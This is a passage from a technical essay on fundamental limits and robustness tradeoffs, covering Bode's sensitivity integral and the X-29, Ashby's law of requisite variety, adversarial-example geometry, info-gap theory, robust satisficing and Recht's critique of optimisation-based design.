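2. Integrating the logarithm of this fraction gives $\frac{\pi}{2}\big(\sum|\mathrm{Re}\,p_i| - \sum|\mathrm{Re}\,q_i|\big)$.
3. The loop is stable, so every $q_i$ has a negative real part and $\sum|\mathrm{Re}\,q_i| = -\sum q_i$.
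4. $N$ has at least two fewer roots than $D$, so adding it leaves the first two coefficients of $D$ unchanged. Those coefficients determine the sum of the roots, so $\sum q_i = \sum p_i$.
5. The integral is therefore $\frac{\pi}{2}\sum(|\mathrm{Re}\,p_i| + \mathrm{Re}\,p_i)$. A stable pole contributes nothing to this sum, and an unstable one contributes $\pi\,\mathrm{Re}\,p_i$.

In the first row of the table, the poles are 1 and −10 without feedback and −4 and −5 with it. Step 2 gives $\frac{\pi}{2}(11-9)$, which is $\pi$.

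The fourth step fails if $L$ shrinks more slowly. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example $L = (s+1)/s^2$, which has only one more pole than zeros. Its integral is $-\pi/2$, so this loop suppresses more than it amplifies. Chen points out in *Principles of Feedback Design* that real machines usually respond too weakly at high frequencies to benefit from this exception. Chen also gives a version for digital controllers that needs no condition on how fast $L$ shrinks, as long as a command can't affect the measurement within the same time step.

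Neither the statement nor the proof of Bode's integral refers to an objective or a best controller, and Stein (2003), in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, stresses that the law applies to every stabilising controller, however it was designed. The integral is therefore free of optimisation in all three ways. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can only move the dirt elsewhere. The equation describes a tradeoff between things somebody wants only after an engineer sets an objective by deciding which frequencies matter.

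### The X-29 aircraft

Stein applied the integral to the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions, the aircraft had an unstable pole at about 6 radians per second, so an uncorrected pitching motion doubled roughly every 0.12 seconds. The area under $\ln|S|$ must therefore be $6\pi$, or about 18.8.

This doesn't yet limit the peak of $|S|$, because the controller could spread the area thinly over a wide range of frequencies. If it spread the area evenly up to 400 radians per second, it would amplify disturbances by only 5%, and if it spread the area up to 4,000, by only 0.5%. But the loop would then have to follow a precise design at all those frequencies. Stein objects that hardware behaves predictably only up to some "available bandwidth". Beyond it, the engineer can be sure only that the loop gain is small, which makes $|S|$ close to 1 and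 its logarithm close to 0.

Stein put the X-29's available bandwidth at about 40 radians per second. Nearly the whole area has to fit below that frequency, so $\ln|S|$ averages $6\pi/40$, or 0.47. The peak can't be lower than the average, which gives

$$\max|S| \;\ge\; e^{6\pi/40} \approx 1.6.$$

A loop that achieved this minimum would amplify disturbances equally at all frequencies up to 40 and suppress none. The X-29 also needed good performance up to about 3 radians per second. Stein assumed that $|S|$ rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1 = 3$ and is flat from there to $\Omega_a = 40$. For an unstable pole $p$, the peak is then

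$$\max|S| = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\Big) \approx 1.73,$$

which Stein rounds to 1.75.

A peak of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of only 34 degrees, and the military specification required 45. Several design teams used automated optimisation tools and argued about the results for years before agreeing that the limit was real. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification.

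Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked these figures at NASA with detailed models of the aircraft. The integral itself was correct to every decimal place printed. For a model with a pole at 3.0517, numerical integration gave 9.5872, which is $\pi$ times the pole.

The bandwidth figure was less certain. Grauer confirmed that 40 radians per second was about right for the X-29, but not for the reasons Stein gave, which were the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. In one model, the actuators limited the basic loop to about 25 radians per second, sensors and filters lowered this to 16, and an extra filter in the control law raised it to 40. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware. For a pole at 6, the minimum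 peak would rise from 1.6 at a bandwidth of 40 to 2.1 at 25 and 3.2 at 16.

Grauer's models also show that the bound is loose. For the two models with poles just above 5, Stein's formula gives a peak of about 1.6, but the actual peaks were 2.0 and 2.7. A high peak also doesn't rule out a phase margin of 45 degrees, since one model had that margin with a peak of 1.8. Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, and concluded that it gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set accurate design limits.

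Two other bounds on the peak need no estimate of available bandwidth. In a digital loop, the sampling rate sets a highest frequency, so the area can't spread without limit. For an unstable pole at 6 and the X-29's effective rate of 40 updates per second, the peak of the sampled loop must be at least $e^{6/40}$, or 1.16, which is a certain but weak bound. The other bound applies to plants that first move the wrong way when given a command, which engineers say have a zero $z$ with a positive real part. Chen shows that if such a plant also has an unstable pole $p$, the peak must be at least $|z+p|/|z-p|$. If $z$ is 1 and $p$ is 2, no linear controller can keep the peak below 3.

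Stein also used the integral to explain why short sticks are harder to balance on a hand than long ones. A stick of length $\ell$ with its weight at the top has an unstable pole at $\sqrt{g/\ell}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. People can control movements up to about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The minimum peak is then 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 7.5 for 15 centimetres.

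### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) sets out a law that limits how far a regulator with few responses can protect an outcome from many disturbances. The law relies only on counting, so it doesn't require a linear system as Bode's integral does. For example, a regulator that can only switch a cooler on or off has two responses with which to protect a room's temperature from changes in the weather.

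| Weather | Cooler off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18° | 17° |
| Warm | 19° | 18° |
| Hot | 20° | 19° |
| Very hot | 21° | 20° |

Without the cooler, the room can have four temperatures. By switching it on only in warm and very hot weather, the regulator can reduce these to two, 18° and 20°. No rule can reduce them to one. Each column contains 18° only once, so two settings can produce 18° in at most two kinds of weather. In general, if each response leads to a different outcome for every disturbance, then

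$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}.$$

Holding the room at one temperature in all four kinds of weather would take at least four settings.

The result is stated without a preferred temperature, is proved only by counting entries, and holds for any rule for choosing responses. Like Bode's integral, it therefore involves no optimisation, but it is much less informative. It treats the difference between 18° and 19° the same as that between 18° and 40°, so it doesn't limit the size of an error. The condition on the columns also matters, because in a room so well insulated that it stays at 18° in all weather, the regulator needs no responses.

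A related law in control theory measures variety in bits. In one second, a deviation in the X-29 could grow by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. To bring it back within its original range, the controller has to distinguish about 400 cases every second, which takes 8.7 bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations*. For a linear system to be stable, its observations must carry information about the state faster than the unstable part expands, even if the sensor responds nonlinearly to the state, as a camera does. Stability is a requirement in this result, and there is no objective to minimise.

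This condition is necessary but may not be enough. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) gives a rate that is sufficient under certain regularity conditions, equal to the expansion rate plus an allowance for uncertainty that doesn't follow a bell curve. The limit hardly matters for a fast, precise sensor. A sensor that sent a 12-bit reading 40 times a second could supply up to 480 bits a second, far more than the minimum of 8.7.

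### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

For classifiers, the results closest to such a law come from geometry. In many dimensions, even a small set of errors can lie close to almost every input. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Each coordinate closely follows a bell curve with that standard deviation. A bell curve has 1% of its mass beyond 2.33 standard deviations, so if a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere and its errors form a cap around one pole, the edge of the cap is only 0.104 above the equator. Half of the sphere lies between the equator and that pole, so at least half of all points are within about 0.1 of an error, whereas two random points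 are about 1.4 apart.

Errors of any other shape would be at least as close. A classical theorem, the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, shows that among all sets of a given size, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance. For an error rate $\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share $\mu$ of its mass. Greater accuracy increases this distance only slowly. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million roughly doubles it, from 0.10 to 0.21.

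The theorem describes a robustness gap that every imperfect classifier on the sphere must have. This isn't a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, because a lower error rate allows a greater distance to the nearest error. The result holds for any training method, and the set it concerns need not consist of errors. The proof does depend on an optimum, since it compares every set with the cap, but the cap is the best possible shape, not the best design for some goal.

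It is much less clear whether the theorem applies to photographs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to images treated as points in a cube, provided the images in a class aren't too densely packed. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube, so they may be packed far too densely for the bound to be useful. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used standard image datasets to estimate how close a set of a given size must come to the rest of the data. The data were much less concentrated than the theorems need. The resulting limits allow far more robustness than existing robust classifiers achieve, so geometry can't explain most of those classifiers' failures.

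One likely reason is that images vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels. If inputs covered a sphere in only 30 dimensions, the typical distance to a 1% error set could be as large as 0.4, about four times the figure for 500 dimensions.

### Fragility that comes from optimising

Jean Carlson and John Doyle described a different source of fragility in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). In their main example, a forester plants trees on a grid and leaves gaps as firebreaks, knowing where sparks are most likely to land. The layout that saves the most timber on average has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Most fires stay small, but the forest is fragile if the pattern of sparks changes or a firebreak has a flaw.

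A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 99% of sparks land in the west of a forest and 1% in the east, and that a fire burns $1000/r$ hectares in an area with $r$ kilometres of firebreak. The forester has 100 kilometres of firebreak to divide, and minimises the average loss by putting 90.9 in the west and 9.1 in the east.

| Where sparks land | Average loss, optimised (hectares) | Average loss, equal division (hectares) |
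|---|---|---|
| 99% west, 1% east (as planned) | 12 | 20 |
| Half in each | 60 | 20 |
| All in the east | 110 | 20 |

Optimising cuts the expected loss by 40% but triples it if the sparks become evenly divided. Unlike the amplification in Bode's integral, this fragility is avoidable, since the forester can divide the firebreaks equally and accept a higher average loss. Highly optimised tolerance therefore describes what optimisation does, and its statement, proof and design method all require an objective. Doyle's 1978 counterexample, in which a controller optimal on average had almost no stability margin, fits this pattern better than it fits a conservation law.

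Engineers can also choose where a system will be fragile without solving an optimisation problem. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, gives the example of the feedback amplifier, which Harold Black invented in 1927 because the gain of vacuum tubes kept drifting. If $A$ is the gain without feedback and $\beta$ the share of the output that two resistors feed back, the gain with feedback is

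$$\frac{A}{1+A\beta} \approx \frac1\beta.$$

If $A$ is 100,000 and $\beta$ is 1/11, the gain is almost exactly 11. Halving $A$ changes it by about 0.01%, but a 10% error in one of the resistors changes it by about 9%. This tradeoff is worthwhile because precise resistors are much easier to make than precise high-gain amplifiers. Khammash finds the same arrangement in a gene circuit where a protein limits its own production. The feedback makes the protein's level much less sensitive to the rate of production but more sensitive to how steeply the feedback responds, which seldom varies.

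Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, make a stronger claim, that building robust controllers necessarily creates some fragilities. One example is TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocol. Its designers wanted a small network with trusted users to keep working through physical attacks on its hardware. Today the hardware is more reliable than the software, the users are less trustworthy than either, and the protocol has security problems. This shows that the protocol is fragile to conditions nobody planned for, but not that every design would have been. Bode's integral supports the claim of necessity for linear feedback loops, but extending that claim to the internet relies on analogy.

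### Whether learned systems have a conserved quantity

If a learned controller and its plant are both linear, Bode's integral applies unchanged. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, calls the integral a key conserved quantity and lists the fundamental limits on policies trained by reinforcement learning as an open question. He also proposes testing what training produces for the plant with a zero at 1 and an unstable pole at 2. If the learned controller is linear, the peak of its sensitivity function must be at least 3, regardless of the amount of training data.

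Most learned controllers are nonlinear, so the effect of feedback on one frequency depends on the size of the disturbance and on the other frequencies present. The usual sensitivity function $S$ therefore doesn't exist. Researchers have replaced it with entropy rates, which measure how much new unpredictability a signal contains per unit of time. In a linear loop with Gaussian noise, the average of $\ln|S|$ equals the entropy rate of the loop's output minus that of the noise. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) uses this difference to generalise Bode's formula to a class of nonlinear systems, and recovers the original formula in the linear case. Intuitively, a limit of this kind exists because a controller acts only on what has already happened, so it can't cancel the part of the noise that is new.

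The extensions lose some of the original's precision. *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* (2018) gives the result for systems with random noise as

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \log|T_{uw}(\omega)|\,d\omega \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{unstable}} p_i,$$

where $T_{uw}$ plays the part of the sensitivity function. The equality has become a lower limit. A controller can do worse than the limit at every frequency, so the total is no longer conserved. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (2022) proposes an information rate as the limiting quantity for nonlinear plants. Any controller that stabilises the plant must exceed a certain value of it, but the paper concedes that its links to established tradeoffs are less explicit than for linear systems. An engineer can't yet use it to calculate a minimum peak, as Stein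 did for the X-29.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare a controller learned from limited data with the one an engineer would choose if the plant were known exactly. The learned controller's risk is its expected extra cost, and it depends on which plant the data came from. They derive a lower bound on the risk averaged over all the plants under consideration. A controller with a lower risk than the bound's risk curve for some plants must have a higher risk for others, which they call a waterbed effect.

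Their introductory example is a single unknown number between −1 and 1, which someone estimates from one reading with a noise variance of 0.5. Using the reading itself gives an expected squared error of 0.5 whatever the number is. Always guessing zero gives no error when the number is zero but an error of 1 at either end. Averaged over the whole range, the errors are:

- 0.50 for the reading itself,
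- 0.33 for always guessing zero,
- 0.20 for a Bayesian estimate that treats all values in the range as equally likely,
- 0.19 for the lower bound that applies to every method.

The Bayesian estimate comes close to the bound, so it can't improve much for some values without getting worse for others. Using the raw reading is far from the bound, so it can improve a lot. The waterbed effect therefore constrains only controllers already close to the best possible. The law is also stated in terms of a risk, and its proof finds the best possible bias, so it is free of optimisation only in that it covers controllers designed by other means.

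For image classifiers, the evidence counts against the simplest candidates for a conserved quantity. Clean and robust accuracy don't have a fixed sum, because the best recent robust networks beat the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues on both. Accuracies under different types of change don't have a fixed sum either. Tramèr and Boneh's limit of 100% on the sum of two such accuracies holds for their artificial data, but their jointly trained CIFAR-10 network reached 128%.

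The structure of classifiers also gives reason to doubt that an exact law holds for every form of them. The proof of Bode's integral depends on the fact that changing a linear loop's response at one frequency changes it at others. But a sufficiently flexible classifier can change its answer in one small region of inputs without changing any other answer. A conserved quantity would have to come from some restriction on the classifier, such as its size or training data. The known results of that kind, including Bubeck and Sellke's, are inequalities.

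## Tradeoffs stated as requirements to be met

A designer can state a level of performance that is good enough, then ask how wrong the model can be before the design misses it. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, in which a person takes an option that reaches an aspiration level without searching for the best one. Simon called this satisficing. For example, someone selling a car might accept the first offer above $8,000. Simon was describing how people behave, but engineers later made satisficing a design method, in which they use any freedom left after meeting the requirement to make the design more robust.

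### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for designers who have an estimate but don't know how wrong it may be. In the version that Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, sets out, the designer surrounds the estimate $\tilde u$ with a family of nested sets $\mathcal{U}(\alpha,\tilde u)$. Every set contains the estimate, and the sets grow with $\alpha$, the horizon of uncertainty, which has no upper limit. The designer also states a requirement, such as that the stress $\rho(q,u)$ in design $q$ must not exceed a critical level $\rho_c$. The robustness function is the largest horizon at which the design is certain to meet it:

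$$\hat\alpha(q,\rho_c) = \max\Big\{\alpha : \max_{u\in\mathcal{U}(\alpha,\tilde u)} \rho(q,u) \le \rho_c\Big\}.$$

One of his examples is a beam fixed at one end, whose load may differ from the estimate $\tilde\varphi$ by up to $\alpha$ at any point. The designer chooses how the thickness varies along a beam of fixed mass. With the best shape, a straight taper, the robustness is

$$\hat\alpha = \tilde\varphi\,\Big(\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma^*} - 1\Big),$$

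where $\sigma_c$ is the highest acceptable stress and $\sigma^*$ is the lowest peak stress that any beam of that mass can have under the estimated load. If the designer demands $\sigma^*$ itself, the beam tolerates no error at all. Accepting 20% more stress lets it tolerate a load 20% above the estimate. Making the beam 10% heavier at the original limit gives a tolerance of 21%, because the stress falls with the square of the mass.

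Ben-Haim's conclusion that optimising performance minimises robustness is easy to misread. For any given mass, the straight taper has both the lowest stress and the greatest robustness, so changing the beam's shape would make it less robust. The designer can make the beam more robust by relaxing the requirement or adding mass. Giving up nominal performance for robustness makes sense only if the robustness curves of two designs cross.

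### Two designs whose curves cross

Ben-Haim (2024), in *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load*, considers a beam that vibrates under a brief load and must not bend by more than an angle $\theta_c$. The robustness of design $q$ is

$$\hat h(q,\theta_c) = \frac{\theta_c - |\tilde\theta(q)|}{s(q)},$$

where $\tilde\theta(q)$ is the deflection under the estimated load and $s(q)$ is the most that one unit of load error can add to it. Suppose that design A bends by 2 degrees under the estimated load and by up to 1 degree more for each unit of error. Design B bends by 2.5 degrees, but each unit of error adds at most 0.5.

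| Largest acceptable deflection (degrees) | Error tolerated by A | Error tolerated by B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | requirement not met |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

The curves cross at a limit of 3 degrees. A designer who can accept 4 degrees should prefer B, although A is better on the nominal model, while one who needs less than 3 should prefer A. The choice also depends on when the deflection matters, because in the lecture's calculations stiffening the beam gives more robustness than damping its motion while the load is acting, but less afterwards.

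An ordinary worst-case calculation uses the same information. With an error of up to $h$, the worst deflection is $2+h$ for A and $2.5+0.5h$ for B, so A is better when $h$ is below 1 and B is better when $h$ is above 1. A designer who knows that the error can't exceed 0.5 would choose A, while one who knows only that a deflection of up to 4 degrees is acceptable would choose B.

### Sniedovich's objection

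The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued that info-gap theory is worst-case optimisation under another name. The robustness function does fit Wald's min-max form, with the roles of maximum and minimum exchanged:

$$\hat\alpha(q,\rho_c) = \max_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}(\alpha,\tilde u)} g(\alpha,u), \qquad g(\alpha,u) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \rho(q,u)\le\rho_c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

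An opponent looks for a value of $u$ that breaks the requirement, and the designer takes the largest $\alpha$ at which the opponent fails.

He also objects that the method explores only the neighbourhood of one estimate, because the calculation widens the set only until the first failure. Suppose one design works for errors up to 2 and fails for all larger ones, while another fails only for errors between 1 and 1.1. The first design ranks higher under info-gap theory, with a robustness of 2 against 1. But if the true error is 5, only the second design works. For a designer whose estimate is little better than a guess, errors of 5 may be as plausible as errors of 1.

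In his 2005 chapter, Ben-Haim replies to the first objection. Because $\alpha$ has no upper limit, he argues, there is no worst case to plan for, and the analysis is worst-case only "up to α". The designer also never tries to make the worst outcome as mild as possible. Both points are correct, but the robustness function can still be written in the form above. On the second objection, the nested sets may eventually include every possible load, but the answer still depends only on the sets up to the first failure. This objection matters less for systems like the beam, where harm grows steadily with the error, so a design that fails at one size of error also fails at every larger one.

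Info-gap theory therefore does need optimisation, but the designer supplies a requirement, such as 4 degrees, and the calculation returns the size of the uncertainty set. Ordinary robust optimisation can also work this way. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the problems it studies can be rewritten as a search for the largest uncertainty set that still allows a given target.

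The designer still has to choose the shape of the sets, and that choice can determine which design is more robust. Suppose one offshore platform fails when the wind load is wrong by 3 units, and another when the wave load is wrong by 2. If errors in both loads grow equally with $\alpha$, the first platform is more robust. If wind errors grow three times as fast as wave errors, the second is more robust, because it tolerates a horizon of 2 and the first tolerates a horizon of only 1.

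Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask why anyone should settle for a good-enough outcome when they could include robustness among the things to optimise. They also ask whether the approach seems sensible only because people tacitly assume that large errors are improbable, even though it is meant to work without probabilities.

### Limiting how fast the shortfall grows

Info-gap robustness measures how far reality can depart from the model before the design misses its target. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, instead limit how fast the shortfall can grow. The planner has past data with distribution $\hat P$ and names an acceptable cost $\tau$, which has to be at least the lowest average cost that any plan achieves on those data. The method then solves

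$$\min_{x,\;k\ge0}\; k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[f(x,z)] \le \tau + k\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\;\text{ for every distribution } P,$$

where $f(x,z)$ is the cost of plan $x$ when the uncertain quantities are $z$, and $\Delta$ is a distance between distributions, usually the transport distance. When $P$ is $\hat P$ the distance is zero, so the plan has to meet the target on the past data. The smallest possible $k$ is called the fragility.

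The two methods can disagree. With a target of 2.7 degrees, beam A meets the target for errors up to 0.7 and beam B only for errors up to 0.4, so info-gap theory favours A. But A's deflection then grows twice as fast, so robust satisficing favours B if large errors are possible.

Long and colleagues use a stock-ordering problem to compare their method with fixing a radius in advance. Suppose ten shops each face demand of between 0 and 100 units, and the forecast is zero. A unit costs 1 if the planner orders it in advance and 2 in an emergency.

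| Actual demand | Cost with no advance order | Cost with 20 units per shop | Cost with 100 units per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 100 units at each of four shops | 800 | 840 | 1,000 |
| 100 units at all ten shops | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

If a planner guards against a total demand of up to 400 units, they order nothing in advance, because in the worst case most of that stock would be in the wrong shops. If they guard against up to 600 units, they order 100 units for every shop. Robust satisficing with a target cost of 200 gives a plan between these two. Its fragility is 1.6, which means the cost exceeds the target by at most 1.6 per unit of demand. Without any advance order, the fragility would be 1.8.

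Long and colleagues concluded from examples like this that the two methods produce different families of plans. But Wang, Ran and colleagues later proved, in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, that the families are the same if both methods use the transport distance and the cost is convex. Both problems can be written with the same constraints on $x$, $k$ and $\tau$. Fixing a radius $r$ means minimising $kr+\tau$, and fixing a target means minimising $k$ for a given $\tau$. If a plan minimises $kr+\tau$, no other plan can have the same $\tau$ and a smaller $k$, so it also solves the target problem. The converse needs the convex cost, which ensures that the lowest $\tau$ any plan can meet follows a convex curve as $k$ changes. Every point on that curve therefore minimises $kr+\tau$ for some radius $r$.

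The middle plan in the table fits this result. If the planner guards against a total demand of exactly 500, every equal stock level from 0 to 100 units per shop has the same worst-case cost of 1,000. A planner adjusting the radius would almost certainly miss the middle plan, whereas the target of 200 selects it directly. In a problem like this, a target gives the planner finer practical control over the result.

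Zhao and colleagues use a similar equivalence to translate between targets and calibrated uncertainty sets. When only the cost is uncertain and some technical conditions hold, each cost target corresponds to a reliability level, such as 90%. The fragility is then how much the worst-case cost rises when the set is enlarged by one unit, so a manager can see what more protection would cost.

Which number to set depends on what the designer knows about the coming shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the extra loss after a shift of transport distance $D$. The part of the bound that depends on the shift and the method's setting is

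- $L D$ for ordinary training, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss,
- $L\max(D-r,\,0)$ plus a penalty that grows with $r$, for a fixed radius $r$,
- $kD+\epsilon$ for a target that allows an extra loss of $\epsilon$ on the training data, where the fragility $k$ is at most $L$.

A radius removes part of the distance, and a target reduces the slope. Li and colleagues found that a radius works better when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, and that a target can work better when the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. These results come from comparing upper bounds, but simulations of a stock-ordering problem supported them.

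They also give a small example in which the loss is $|1-xz|$, every training case has $z=1$, and $x$ must lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training and training with any radius below 1 both give $x=1$, while a target that allows a loss of 0.2 gives $x=0.8$. If $z$ rises to 1.5, the loss is 0.5 at $x=1$ and 0.2 at $x=0.8$. If $z$ falls to 0.5, the losses are 0.5 and 0.6, so the target helps only when $z$ rises.

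### Targets for learned systems

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) applies robust satisficing to classifiers, combining several trained models by taking a weighted average of their predicted probabilities. The uncertain quantity is how often each class occurs, and the method picks the weights with the lowest fragility. On four text datasets, the paper reports better results than group DRO and other robust methods, especially under severe shifts. The loss is convex in the weights, so both directions of the argument above also hold for the paper's measure of distance, a divergence. A fixed-radius method with the same measure of distance and a well-chosen radius should therefore be able to find the same weights. Any advantage over such a method would come from a target being easier to set well than a radius.

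The equivalence doesn't extend to training a whole neural network, where the loss isn't convex. *Iterative Robust Satisficing*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a training method that takes about as much computation per step as ordinary training. In tests that included rare image classes and misleading clues, the paper reports higher accuracy on minority and worst-off groups with no loss of overall accuracy. According to *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), satisficing also generally beat fixed-radius methods on well-known datasets, with both tuned on held-out data. Most of this evidence comes from the methods' developers. Independent comparisons, like those that weakened earlier claims about domain generalisation, would be more convincing.

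### Recht's case against starting from a cost

Satisficing still requires a calculation that designers can carry out. In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht doubts that optimisation can be the foundation of engineering, partly because realistic problems are too hard to solve. When a controller has to plan many steps ahead, designers can't solve the problem exactly, so they use approximations and can't be sure they are solving the problem they wrote down. With noisy measurements, the exact problem is at best PSPACE-complete, which almost certainly rules out any fast general method, and at worst no program can solve it. Designers can solve the LQR problem exactly, but its margins disappear when the controller has to estimate the state.

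Recht also argues that an optimiser gives up anything left out of the problem if doing so lowers the cost function, so the designer has to write every concern into the cost function, the constraints or the solution method. He doesn't expect this to be enough, so he looks to engineering experience and trials for robustness. In the preceding lecture post, he calls optimal control "merely one tool in the toolbox". He does find optimisation useful for adjusting a design, because setting the two weight matrices of an LQR is easier than setting a few dozen controller gains by hand.

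Defenders of optimisation can answer that constraints are a good way to state requirements. Suppose an engineer is choosing between three controllers:

| Controller | Cost | Phase margin (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20 |
| Q | 14 | 46 |
| R | 30 | 60 |

If the engineer adds robustness to the cost function by subtracting 0.1 for each degree of margin, the scores are 8, 9.4 and 24, and the optimiser picks the fragile controller P. If the engineer instead requires a margin of at least 45 degrees and minimises the original cost, the optimiser picks Q, and the engineer doesn't have to decide how much extra cost a degree of margin justifies. Long and colleagues extend their method in this way, setting a separate target for each of several goals, but the planner then has to weight the fragilities against one another.

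Written requirements are also easier to check than an engineer's judgement. If an experienced engineer rejects a controller because it feels twitchy, a colleague can't easily tell whether the objection is sound. If the requirement is a phase margin of at least 45 degrees, the colleague can test whether the design meets it, and can sometimes prove that no design could.

Even a thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and they cover only the conditions tested. For example, KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself before anyone trained an opponent to beat it.

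None of this answers Recht's point about concerns that nobody has thought of. An optimiser can't enforce a constraint that nobody wrote down. But if a trial reveals an unexpected problem, the engineer can add a requirement that addresses it to the next design.
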